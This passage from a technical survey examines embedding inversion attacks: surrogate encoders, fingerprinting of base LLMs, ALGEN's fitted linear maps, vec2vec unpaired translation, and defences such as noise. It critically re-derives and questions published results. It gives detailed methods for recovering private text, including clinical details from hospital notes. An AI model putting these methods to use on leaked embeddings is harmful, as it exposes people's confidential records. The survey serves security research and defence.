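Here $e_p$ is a real target embedding and $e_t$ is a surrogate embedding of an external text. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two, it gives every embedding a probability of 0.5 and the expression equals about −1.39. Other methods use this kind of training to align two spaces without any known pairs, but this one uses it in addition to known pairs.

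The last component is the decoder, DialoGPT-small, a language model trained on conversations. It learns to write texts from both kinds of embedding, real ones for the leaked texts and surrogate ones for the external corpus. Its loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss of an inverter, and everything trains together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

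Huang and colleagues also enlarge the leaked set with altered copies of its sentences. In their preferred version, a language model replaces up to two words per sentence with synonyms. Training takes about 15 hours, after which the decoder works on stolen embeddings without the surrogate.

### How much the surrogate helps

Huang and colleagues tested three target encoders: OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, Sentence-BERT (SBERT) and Sentence-T5. They drew 8,000 leaked texts from each of three collections: QNLI, which contains questions and answers from Wikipedia, IMDB film reviews and AG News articles. For comparison, a direct attack trained the same decoder on the leaked pairs alone. These are the ROUGE-L scores, from 0 to 1:

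| Texts | OpenAI, direct | OpenAI, surrogate | SBERT, direct | SBERT, surrogate | Sentence-T5, direct | Sentence-T5, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 0.143 | 0.223 | 0.126 | 0.193 | 0.146 | 0.199 |
| IMDB | 0.113 | 0.199 | 0.114 | 0.169 | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| AG News | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.104 |

The surrogate helped in every case, with relative gains of 36% to 107%, but the absolute scores are low. The largest relative gain, on OpenAI embeddings of AG News, raised ROUGE-L to only 0.127, and the best score in the table is 0.223, so most of the original wording is missing. The sample reconstructions from QNLI often keep the subject but lose details. A question about Nigeria's population in 2009 was reconstructed with the year 2011, and an Air Force base in Tucson became a military airport.

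The external corpus doesn't have to resemble the stolen texts. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with everyday chat, the score for OpenAI embeddings of QNLI fell only from 0.223 to 0.207.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with SBERT as the target and QNLI as the texts:

| Method | ROUGE-L with 500 leaked pairs | ROUGE-L with 8,000 leaked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 0.0617 | 0.1264 |
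| Surrogate without consistency or adversarial training | 0.1001 | 0.1701 |
| Surrogate with adversarial training | 0.1192 | 0.1909 |
| Surrogate with consistency losses | 0.1251 | 0.1982 |
| Full method | 0.1372 | 0.1934 |

With 500 pairs, each part of the method improved the score. With 8,000, the full method did slightly worse than the consistency losses alone, scoring 0.1934 against 0.1982. The difference may be noise, but the result gives no reason to add the discriminator when an attacker has that many pairs.

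With 8,000 pairs, about two thirds of the full method's gain over the direct attack was present before any training to imitate the target. The benefit may therefore come more from training the decoder on additional text than from the quality of the imitation.

Huang and colleagues also trained the decoder on the target model's real embeddings of the external corpus, to simulate a perfect surrogate. They scored the results by the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed texts. The actual attack reached about 77% of the perfect-surrogate score with 8,000 leaked pairs, and about half with 2,000.

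The choice of public encoder inside the surrogate changed the similarity score by less than two percentage points for any target, even when the surrogate contained the target encoder itself. In that case the adapter only has to pass its input through unchanged, so the attack should come close to the result for a perfect surrogate. The score improved very little, which suggests the remaining gap has more to do with how the adapter trains than with differences between encoders.

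### The clinical notes

The most striking results come from MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified hospital records from intensive care. Huang and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each note, leaked 4,000 notes to the attacker and used SBERT as the target. They then counted how often the reconstruction contained the right details:

| Detail | Direct attack | Surrogate attack |
|---|---|---|
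| Age | 7.8% | 98.8% |
| Sex | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Disease | 19.4% | 79.1% |
| Symptom | 22.2% | 79.5% |
| Medical history | 17.5% | 65.4% |

The figures for patients' sex are little evidence of a gain, because the direct attack also got sex right in nearly 95% of cases despite failing on almost everything else. The other gains are surprisingly large, given that this attack had half as many leaked pairs as the main tests and an external corpus of everyday chat. Its sample reconstructions are almost word for word. One reproduces a patient's age, heart condition and devices exactly, but replaces "a history of" with "a past of". In others, "altered" becomes "different" and "increasing" becomes "worsening".

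The synonym rewriting makes these kinds of change to the leaked sentences. The decoder may have learned to paraphrase in this way and then done the same with new notes. But if some test notes were also in the leaked set, or were near-copies of notes in it, the decoder could have produced the same results by repeating rewrites from its training. Near-copies are likely because the opening sentences of hospital notes follow set patterns. Unless this explanation is ruled out, 99% should not be treated as the recovery rate for notes the attacker has never seen.

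### Finding the base model behind a private one

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* describes a way to find a ready-made surrogate for inverting the hidden states of large language models. Most developers fine-tune or merge open models instead of training their own from scratch, so an attacker who recognises the base model can download it. To recognise it, the attacker must be able to send texts to the target and see the resulting hidden states, as an outside safety auditor might.

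The attacker first runs a set of texts through each well-known open model and trains an autoencoder on the hidden states. An autoencoder compresses a vector and then rebuilds it, and it is accurate only on vectors like those it trained on. The attacker then sends the same texts to the target and measures the reconstruction error $r_i$ of each autoencoder on the target's hidden states $h$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_i \{\, r_i(h) : r_i(h) \le \tau \,\}$$

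The base model is the one with the lowest error, provided that error is below a threshold $\tau$. If no autoencoder has an error below $\tau$, the attacker treats the target as a closed model.

The researchers tested this on 75 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, 70 merged models and 56 LoRA-style adapters, with 13 other models for comparison. The errors separated most of the Llama 3 derivatives from the rest, and they attribute the exceptions to models whose names gave the wrong base model. When they used autoencoders for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 together, the method identified a model's family almost perfectly.

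*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. It builds a fingerprint from refusal vectors, which are directions in a model's hidden states linked to declining a request. The fingerprint identified the correct base model for all 76 derived models from six families. The true base was always among the six candidates, so this test doesn't show how well the method would recognise a model from an unknown family.

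### Running the inversion on the base model

The base model can serve as the surrogate as it is, but the attacker can also fine-tune it to imitate the target more closely. Starting from the base, this training minimises the distance between the two models' hidden states at layer $l$ over the attacker's own texts $x_i$:

$$f_{\text{surrogate}} = \arg\min_{f}\sum_i \lVert h_l^{f}(x_i) - h_l^{\text{target}}(x_i)\rVert_2$$

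Instead of training an inverter, this attack adjusts a trial input until the surrogate reproduces the stolen hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski's attack on GPT-2 uses the same method. The attack then picks the token whose vector is closest to each adjusted input vector. It treats each input vector as a mixture of 4,096 fixed directions, which makes the search far smaller than weighing all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

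The researchers used Llama 3 8B as the surrogate for two targets, a medical fine-tune called Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They attacked hidden states from the middle layer, using long prompts. These are the best token F1 scores, from 0 to 100, with the result for Llama 3's own hidden states and weights under similar settings in the last row:

| Target | Surrogate | Mental-health questions | Coding prompts |
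|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama 3 8B, unchanged | 32.1 | 18.6 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Llama 3 8B, tuned to imitate | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, unchanged | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B, tuned to imitate | 30.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | None needed | 90.6 | 76.2 |

Tuning helped with the medical model but made little difference for Llama 3.1, perhaps partly because Llama 3.1 is less closely related to Llama 3. The identification test counted a version of Llama 3.1 among the 13 models not derived from Llama 3.

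Both targets scored far below the last row. In the final step, a small error can make the wrong token closest, because many tokens have similar vectors. Even with the right weights, the attack sometimes wrote "boyfriend" for "friend". Using public layers hurt Politis and Pappas's attack much less, but their target had only light fine-tuning and their passages were short. Their attack also checked whole candidate tokens against the hidden states, so it never had to round an adjusted vector to the nearest token.

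### Training an inverter when no base model fits

If the target matches no known base model, the attacker instead trains a native inverter (T5-base and an adapter) on hidden states obtained by querying the target. This needs many queries but no surrogate.

With Llama 3.1 as the target, an inverter trained on a large collection of instructions exactly recovered 61.4% of new prompts from the same collection, with a token F1 of 96.9. These prompts averaged 26 tokens. On a different collection, whose prompts averaged 89 tokens, it exactly recovered 13.0%, with a token F1 of 65.8. A separate version for long prompts, trained on fewer than 10,000 general examples, did well on mental-health questions but poorly on code. In one failure, it replaced most of a database table with markers for unknown tokens.

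The researchers also ran the long-prompt inverter for Llama 3.1, unchanged, on hidden states from Llama 3. It scored a token F1 of 78.6 on mental-health questions and 40.6 on coding prompts, close to its results on Llama 3.1 itself. An earlier test in the opposite direction, which searched through a tuned Llama 3 for inputs that matched Llama 3.1's hidden states, scored only 30.8 and 16.7. The two tests used different numbers of prompts, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a trained inverter is much less affected by differences between related models than a search that relies on the surrogate's exact weights.

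## Fitting a linear map from a few known texts

Huang and colleagues' surrogate converts the attacker's vectors to match the target's, so each new target needs a new decoder. An attacker can instead train one inverter for their own encoder, then fit a map from the target's vectors into that encoder's space. If the map is a single matrix, the attacker can compute it almost instantly from known pairs of vectors for the same texts, and the inverter needs no further training.

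### How ALGEN works

Chen and colleagues built ALGEN on this idea. The attacker first trains a decoder to invert the embeddings of a local encoder, an open model that they run themselves. This step doesn't involve the target. For the encoder, Chen and colleagues used the small version of Google's FLAN-T5, which gives embeddings of 512 numbers. They trained the decoder in three hours on one GPU, using 150,000 English texts from MultiHPLT, a public collection of web text.

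The attacker then takes $b$ texts whose target embeddings they already have and runs them through the local encoder. This gives two matrices with one row per text: $E_V$ holds the target's $m$-dimensional embeddings, and $E_A$ holds the local encoder's $n$-dimensional embeddings. The attacker looks for the $m \times n$ matrix $W$ that brings $E_V W$ as close as possible to $E_A$.

To invert a stolen embedding $e_V$, the attacker multiplies it by $W$ and gives the result to the decoder:

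$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{dec}_A(e_V W)$$

For another target, only $W$ changes. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, a 2026 paper, uses the same kind of map on embeddings of pictures.

In ALGEN, the attacker needs the known texts as well as their embeddings, because $E_A$ comes from running those texts through the local encoder. Raelijohn and colleagues nonetheless list ALGEN as working from leaked embeddings alone. If the text-embedding pairs come from a leak, the attacker doesn't need to query the target.

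### Deriving the matrix

The best $W$ minimises the total squared error over the known pairs:

$$J(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert E_A - E_V W\rVert_F^2$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ means the sum of the squares of all entries. Differentiating with respect to $W$ gives

$$\nabla J(W) = E_V^\top E_V W - E_V^\top E_A$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$E_V^\top E_V W = E_V^\top E_A$$

If $E_V^\top E_V$ has an inverse, multiplying both sides by it gives the formula that Chen and colleagues print:

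$$W = (E_V^\top E_V)^{-1}E_V^\top E_A$$

The $m \times m$ matrix $E_V^\top E_V$ often has no inverse. It is built from $b$ embeddings and is invertible only if at least $m$ of them are linearly independent, meaning that none of those $m$ is a weighted sum of the others. The target encoders in the ALGEN tests produce embeddings of $m$ = 768, 1,536 or 3,072 numbers, and the main tests use at most 1,000 pairs. The printed formula therefore never applies to the two OpenAI encoders in those tests, and with 500 pairs or fewer it applies to none of the encoders.

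The pseudo-inverse $E_V^+$ fills the gap, because it exists for every matrix. The solution becomes $W = E_V^+E_A$, and when there are fewer pairs than dimensions and the known embeddings are linearly independent,

$$E_V^+ = E_V^\top (E_V E_V^\top)^{-1}$$

In that case infinitely many matrices fit the known pairs perfectly, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. Chen and colleagues' code must do something equivalent, since they report scores for a single pair. They found that with up to 100 pairs, the mapped embeddings of the known texts matched the local ones perfectly, as expected from this solution.

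A perfect fit on known texts says little about new ones. Any new embedding $e$ splits into a part $e_\parallel$, which is a weighted sum of the known embeddings, and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to all of them. The pseudo-inverse solution sends the second part to zero:

$$eW = e_\parallel W + e_\perp W = e_\parallel W$$

The map discards any part of an embedding outside the span of the known embeddings (the set of all their weighted sums). With 30 pairs, the span covers at most 30 of the 1,536 dimensions of text-embedding-ada-002.

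### An example in two dimensions

Take again the two encoders that place "dog" and "invoice" in different directions. The target places them at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the local encoder at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). With both words as known pairs, $E_V$ is the identity matrix, so $W$ equals $E_A$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the attacker steals a new embedding, (0.6, 0.8). It is 0.6 of "dog" plus 0.8 of "invoice", and the map keeps those proportions:

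$$(0.6,\ 0.8)\,W = 0.6\,(0,\ 1) + 0.8\,(-1,\ 0) = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$$

This is exactly right, because the two spaces differ only by a rotation of 90 degrees.

Now suppose the attacker knows only "dog". The pseudo-inverse gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (0.6,\ 0.8)\,W = (0,\ 0.6)$$

The "invoice" part is lost. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the right answer, but it points in exactly the same direction as the local encoder's embedding of "dog". The map would send every other embedding with a "dog" component in that direction too.

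### Whether one known pair is enough

Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN on 200 texts from the same collection as the decoder's training texts. They report ROUGE-L scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, at each number of known pairs for two of the target encoders, mT5 (a multilingual relative of T5) and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

| Known pairs | mT5 | text-embedding-ada-002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.27 | 9.27 |
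| 10 | 18.40 | 18.35 |
| 30 | 20.46 | 19.72 |
| 100 | 26.43 | 23.82 |
| 500 | 40.04 | 37.70 |
| 1,000 | 43.35 | 41.45 |

With 1,000 pairs, scores for the six target encoders ranged from 38.27 for GTR-base to 45.75 for T5. The decoder scored 54.16 on the local encoder's own embeddings, which need no map, and 7.09 on random vectors. Scores rose slowly between 2,000 and 8,000 pairs.

Chen and colleagues say that one known pair is enough for a partially successful attack. The algebra contradicts this. With a single pair of embeddings $v_1$ and $a_1$, the map reduces to

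$$eW = \frac{e \cdot v_1}{\lVert v_1 \rVert^2}\, a_1$$

When the attacker has only one known text, the fitted map turns every stolen embedding into a multiple of $a_1$, that text's local embedding. The decoder would then receive a recipe and a legal contract as vectors along the same line, differing only in length or, rarely, in sign.

The length evidently made no difference. Chen and colleagues also tried a regularised version of the map, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large entries:

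$$W = (E_V^\top E_V + \lambda I)^{-1}E_V^\top E_A$$

For embeddings of length 1 and a single pair, this only divides the mapped vector by $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 10$ the vector is one eleventh as long, yet the score was 9.27 at all six settings of $\lambda$ and for both encoders. The most likely explanation is that the decoder wrote the same text for all 200 embeddings, and that 9.27 is how much this text overlapped with the originals by chance.

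A fixed text could beat random vectors because a real embedding probably leads the decoder to write more ordinary prose, with words that many texts share. That makes 9.27 a better baseline for this test than 7.09. Ten pairs gain about nine points over that baseline and 30 pairs about eleven, so a handful of leaked texts reveals something, but a single text doesn't.

With more pairs, regularisation helped little. The best setting of $\lambda$ added at most 1.1 points, while $\lambda = 10$ cut the mT5 score with 1,000 pairs from 43.35 to 25.84.

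The map looks better when measured by cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues report that mapped embeddings generally have a similarity above 0.8 to the correct local ones, rising to 0.93 for text-embedding-ada-002 with 1,000 pairs. If the similarity is above 0.8 even with one pair, when every mapped embedding points the same way, then FLAN-T5 must place unrelated texts very close together. One of their noise tests supports this. On SNLI, a collection of short sentences, added noise lowered the similarity for T5 only from 0.96 to 0.85, but ROUGE-L fell from 42.9 to 22.8, compared with 12.4 for random vectors.

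### Why vec2text does badly with 1,000 pairs

When Chen and colleagues trained vec2text on the same 1,000 pairs, it scored 10.26 on GTR-base, compared with ALGEN's 38.27. Morris and colleagues had recovered most 32-token texts exactly from the same encoder's embeddings, but they trained on millions of passages.

ALGEN's decoder has already learned from 150,000 public texts how to turn an embedding into English, so the known pairs are needed only to fit the linear map. Vec2text has to use the pairs to learn both how to interpret the target's embeddings and how to generate text from them. It also has two models to train, the second a corrector. In Chen and colleagues' test, adding the corrector lowered the score for three of the four encoders.

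Feedback from the target encoder doesn't help a corrector with so little training. In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) also trained vec2text on 1,000 pairs, then ran 50 rounds of correction, keeping eight drafts at a time. Vec2text sent an average of 3,144 texts to the encoder for each embedding, and its final output scored no better than its first draft.

The comparison therefore shows that ALGEN makes better use of a small leak, but not that it is the better inverter. An attacker who can query the encoder freely has no reason to stop at 1,000 pairs. Running a fully trained native inverter on the same test texts would show how much accuracy the map loses. Chen and colleagues don't include this test, and they don't report exact matches, so their results can't be compared with the rates that Elaasar and Lopes reported for native inverters.

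### Other kinds of text

Leaked documents may look nothing like the decoder's training texts. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran the decoder trained on MultiHPLT on English passages from mMarco, a collection made for search engines. They compared it with a decoder trained on mMarco itself. These are the ROUGE-L scores with 1,000 known pairs:

| Target encoder | Decoder trained on mMarco | Decoder trained on MultiHPLT |
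|---|---|---|
| T5 | 29.29 | 21.76 |
| mT5 | 25.48 | 19.33 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 24.18 | 19.07 |
| mBERT | 21.30 | 17.16 |
| GTR-base | 19.22 | 15.27 |

The change of domain lowered the score by 19% to 26%. The reconstructions also kept few phrases. BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs, was between 2.3 and 5.7, compared with 26 to 34 in the main test.

The gap between the two collections is even larger when the decoder has trained on the right one. For text-embedding-ada-002, the score was 41.45 on MultiHPLT and 24.18 on mMarco. Stock phrases may explain part of this gap. The best reconstructions from MultiHPLT include a TripAdvisor notice about guest reviews and instructions for Windows System Restore, the sort of text many websites repeat. The decoder could have seen near-copies among its 150,000 training texts.

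The reconstructions were less reliable on details that change from page to page. The reconstruction of an advertisement for flights from Hermosillo in Mexico kept nearly every word but replaced the city with Las Vegas. "KOffice Project Reviews" became "DevOps Project Reviews".

Chen and colleagues measured this on the MultiHPLT test texts by using a program to find names, dates and numbers in the originals and the reconstructions. The F1 score over these items, rather than over tokens, was between 19.7 and 23.9 out of 100 for five encoders. Product names scored highest, at 49 to 55, followed by organisations at 28 to 34, places at 11 to 22 and dates at 11 to 15. An attacker who wants to know where and when something happened would usually get a wrong answer in a fluent sentence. ALGEN's results are weaker still when the decoder and the stolen text are in different languages. *LAGO* (2025)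 addresses this problem by extending ALGEN's map.

### An independent rerun

Kim and colleagues repeated ALGEN in 2026 with the same decoder model, 150,000 MultiHPLT texts and 1,000 known pairs, also from MultiHPLT. They tested on 200 texts from MS MARCO (the English original of mMarco) and 200 from PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), so neither the decoder nor the map was trained on text from the target domains.

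| Target encoder | MS MARCO | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 14.16 | 13.76 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 15.65 | 14.96 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 13.69 | 14.19 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 14.79 | 13.94 |

These ROUGE-L scores are only a little above chance. When Kim and colleagues added overwhelming random noise to the PubMed embeddings, ALGEN still scored 8.85. In one example, the original text describes BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation. ALGEN produced a sentence about an "Intelligent Storage Unit" for "building data structures", which has two or three of the original words but is about a different subject.

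The GTR-base result is close to the 15.27 that Chen and colleagues got across domains, so it broadly confirms their finding. Kim and colleagues did not test the scores of 38 to 46, because they never took the known pairs and the stolen texts from the same collection. They were also promoting their own method, which refits its map while it queries the target to search for the text.

Huang and colleagues' surrogate attack did worse in the same rerun, with ROUGE-L between 5.2 and 6.7. Its adapter produced vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.005 to the real embeddings, so it had learned essentially nothing about the target. Their original experiments had mostly used 8,000 leaked pairs from the same collection as the stolen texts. With 1,000 pairs from a different collection, a plain matrix was more dependable.

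### Whether the decoder or the map is the bottleneck

Chen and colleagues think the decoder limits ALGEN more than the map does, because the mapped embeddings are very similar to the correct local ones, and the decoder reaches only 54.16 even on embeddings that need no map.

Their main test supports this. Across the six encoders, using mapped embeddings instead of local ones lowered the score by 8 to 16 points, but the decoder was already 46 points short of a perfect score with local embeddings. Some of that shortfall may come from the local encoder, since a small model's 512-number embedding may not preserve the full wording, and a better decoder couldn't recover what is missing.

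On mMarco the map is clearly the larger problem. The decoder trained there scored 54.47 on local embeddings, almost the same as in the main test, but only 19 to 29 on mapped ones, a drop of 25 to 35 points. The cosine similarity did not reflect this drop. For text-embedding-ada-002, it was 0.91 on mMarco and 0.93 on MultiHPLT.

More known pairs might not close the gap. Chen and colleagues' scores levelled off after about 2,000 pairs, and Kim and colleagues saw diminishing gains between 100 and 5,000. When Kim and colleagues used a decoder about ten times larger, scores generally improved but remained well below those of their own method. On PubMed texts, the map's output had cosine similarities of only 0.32 and 0.28 to the target's embeddings for the two OpenAI encoders. Those figures aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 0.93, because they measure closeness in the target's space, where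 unrelated texts may lie much further apart than in FLAN-T5's.

### When a linear map is enough

A matrix can map one space exactly onto another only if the two differ by a linear transformation. The simplest case is an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect a space but preserves all lengths and angles. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee on how closely such a map can align two models' spaces when roughly the same texts are similar in both.

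Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the two models' embeddings of text $i$, each with $D$ numbers. Suppose the dot products $x_i \cdot x_j$ and $y_i \cdot y_j$ differ by at most $\delta$, as a root-mean-square average over all pairs of texts. Then the best orthogonal matrix $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[\lVert Qx_i - y_i\rVert^2\right] \le \sqrt{2D}\,\delta$$

The matrix $Q$ is $UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $YX^\top$, the product of the two matrices of known embeddings.

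For embeddings of realistic size, the guarantee is useful only when $\delta$ is small. With $D = 768$, the factor $\sqrt{2D}$ is about 39. Two unrelated embeddings of length 1 have a squared distance of 2, so the bound improves on that only if $\delta$ is below about 0.05. Guaranteeing an average cosine similarity of 0.9 requires $\delta$ of about 0.005. Maystre and colleagues show that no better worst-case bound of this form exists, but actual pairs of models can align far better than the worst case.

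An orthogonal map also works better than an arbitrary matrix when few pairs are known, because it is much more constrained. In the two-dimensional example, only two orthogonal maps fit "dog" alone, a rotation and a mirror image, and the rotation is exactly right. When Maystre and colleagues aligned monthly versions of a film recommendation model, the orthogonal map did better than the unrestricted linear one at finding similar films and predicting genres. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a few known categories were enough to fit an orthogonal map between CLIP and FLAVA, two models that embed pictures and text together, and that adding more helped little.

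The spaces of different text encoders may not match closely enough to fit a linear map from a handful of pairs. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the distances between the same documents in the spaces of Mistral's and OpenAI's encoders. The two sets of distances had a correlation above 0.8 for documents close together, but nearly zero for documents far apart. The spaces therefore match well in which texts are neighbours but much less well in how the neighbourhoods are arranged, and a single matrix has to get both right.

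They then gave several methods two sets of embeddings with 30% of their documents in common, along with a few known matches, and asked which other embeddings belonged to the same document. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for mistral-embed and text-embedding-3-small on a collection of scientific abstracts:

| Method | 15 known matches | 20 known matches | 30 known matches |
|---|---|---|---|
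| Least-squares linear map | 3.7 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Orthogonal map | 8.9 | 16.8 | 40.1 |
| Small neural network | 2.5 | 6.7 | 18.3 |
| Geometric Embedding Hashing | 85.8 | 85.1 | 85.3 |

The orthogonal map did better than the unrestricted one every time, mainly because far fewer of its proposed matches were wrong. A neural network's extra flexibility helped little with so few examples. This task is stricter than inversion in one respect, because a map scores nothing if its output is near the right document but closer to another one, while a decoder might still produce text on the right subject.

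Chen, Cao and colleagues propose Geometric Embedding Hashing, which compares embeddings by their distances to the known matches instead of fitting a map. It can measure these distances separately in each space, and it gives little weight to distant matches. It repeats the comparison with many small selections of matches and counts how often two embeddings are each other's best fit. Pairs with high counts become known matches in the next round. On another collection, the F1 score was 70.5 with these rounds and 1.9 without them.

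An attacker who owns a collection of texts that partly overlaps with the stolen database could get more known pairs by matching those texts to the stolen embeddings. This requires many stolen embeddings and a real overlap. The matches only identify texts the attacker already has, but the correct pairs could help fit a map for the rest of the database.

### Defences against a fitted map

A defence that only applies a fixed linear change to the embeddings should do little against ALGEN, because the attacker fits $W$ to the altered embeddings and so compensates for the change. Chen and colleagues tested shuffling the numbers in each embedding and a watermark called WET, which multiplies each embedding by a secret matrix. On SNLI, the ROUGE-L score for text-embedding-ada-002 fell from 38.2 to 33.9 with shuffling and to 31.7 with WET. In theory, one fixed shuffle should have no effect, since it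 only reorders the coordinates. The cosine similarity of the mapped embeddings stayed the same, but Chen and colleagues don't explain why the ROUGE-L score fell.

No matrix can predict random noise, however. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of noise designed for local differential privacy, which limits how much a released embedding can reveal about its text. At the weakest setting, classifiers that used the embeddings stayed almost as accurate as before, but ROUGE-L for T5 on SNLI fell from 42.9 to about 11.5.

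By Chen and colleagues' own baseline, the noise stopped ALGEN completely. Random vectors scored 12.4 on the same texts, so the attack's remaining score is not evidence that it recovered any text. Chen and colleagues still count the defence as a failure, because the attack keeps more than a quarter of its original score.

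## Matching two embedding spaces without any known texts

ALGEN works only if the attacker has some texts along with their embeddings from the target encoder. Someone who steals a database of vectors made by an unknown encoder may have no such pairs and no way to query the encoder. They can still embed other texts with their own encoder and look for a map between the two sets of vectors, even though no text appears in both. If the map is good, they can translate the stolen vectors into their own encoder's space and use any inverter that works there.

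### Why the shape of a space can be enough

Suppose one encoder places texts about medicine, law and sport in three clusters. Medicine and law have a similarity of 0.5, law and sport 0.2, and medicine and sport 0.1. A second encoder also produces three clusters, but nobody knows what they contain. Clusters 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.5, clusters 1 and 3 have 0.2, and clusters 1 and 2 have 0.1. Cluster 3 must be law, because only law belongs to both the 0.5 pair and the 0.2 pair. That makes cluster 2 medicine and cluster 1 sport. Thousands of texts form a cloud of points with a shape that someone could recognise however the space is rotated.

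This only works if different models agree on which texts are similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks increasingly do agree, because they are all converging on the same statistical model of the world. They describe each model $f$ by its kernel, a table of the dot products between every two inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

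Two models can produce completely different vectors and still have the same kernel. Huh and colleagues compared models by how many nearest neighbours they shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also arranged picture captions more similarly to how vision models arranged the corresponding pictures.

Gröger and colleagues disputed part of this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that larger models get inflated similarity scores. After they corrected for this, models still increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Chen, Cao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in text encoders, whose distances agreed only for documents that were close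 together.

Relative representations are a simple way to use this agreement. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed list of anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ instead of by its coordinates:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big)$$

Rotating, reflecting or rescaling the space doesn't change the angles between vectors, so it doesn't change $r(x)$. Moschella and colleagues compared about 20,000 English words in FastText and Word2Vec, two older models that give each word one vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.01 between a word's two vectors and 0.86 between its two relative representations, which used 300 anchors. But the anchors were the same 300 words in both models, so this method needs known pairs. An attacker who has no known pairs must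 find anchors another way or use a method that doesn't need them.

### How vec2vec learns a translation

Jha and colleagues proposed a stronger form of the hypothesis for text encoders, in which the shared structure is strong enough for a network to learn a translation without any pairs. Their method, vec2vec, trains on embeddings $u$ from the unknown encoder and embeddings $v$ from the attacker's own. Input adapters $A_1$ and $A_2$ convert the two kinds of vector into a shared space, a common network $T$ processes them there, and output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$ convert them back. Combining these parts gives two translations and two reconstructions:

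$$F_1(u) = B_2(T(A_1(u))), \qquad R_1(u) = B_1(T(A_1(u)))$$

$$F_2(v) = B_1(T(A_2(v))), \qquad R_2(v) = B_2(T(A_2(v)))$$

$F_1$ maps a stolen embedding into the attacker's space, and $F_2$ maps in the opposite direction. $R_1$ and $R_2$ each map an embedding into the shared space and then back to its original space.

Training combines four kinds of loss. The adversarial loss uses discriminators, as in Huang and colleagues' surrogate attack. One discriminator $D$ tries to distinguish real embeddings in the attacker's space from translated ones, while $F_1$ learns to fool it:

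$$\min_{F_1}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_v[\log D(v)] + \mathbb{E}_u[\log(1 - D(F_1(u)))]$$

Another discriminator does the same for $F_2$, and two more work on the vectors inside the shared space. The reconstruction loss penalises any information lost on the way through the shared space, and the cycle-consistency loss penalises a round trip through the other encoder's space that ends somewhere else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\lVert R_1(u) - u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert R_2(v) - v\rVert^2$$

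$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} = \mathbb{E}\lVert F_2(F_1(u)) - u\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert F_1(F_2(v)) - v\rVert^2$$

A bad translation could still satisfy all three. If $F_1$ turned texts about sport into realistic vectors for texts about law, and the reverse, the discriminators might not notice, and $F_2$ could undo the swap on the way back. The fourth loss, vector space preservation, requires translation to leave the similarities between texts as they were. For batches of $n$ embeddings it is

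$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VSP}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\big(u_i\cdot u_j - F_1(u_i)\cdot F_1(u_j)\big)^2 + \big(v_i\cdot v_j - F_2(v_i)\cdot F_2(v_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

In the earlier example, swapping law and sport would change the similarity between medicine and law from 0.5 to 0.1, which this loss penalises. (The formula that Jha and colleagues print compares similarities within one batch to those within translations of an unrelated batch. That is presumably a misprint, since the two have no reason to agree.)

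All of these parts seem necessary. In translation from GTE to GTR, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates 91% of the time. This top-1 accuracy fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the cycle-consistency loss, the preservation loss or the discriminators in the shared space.

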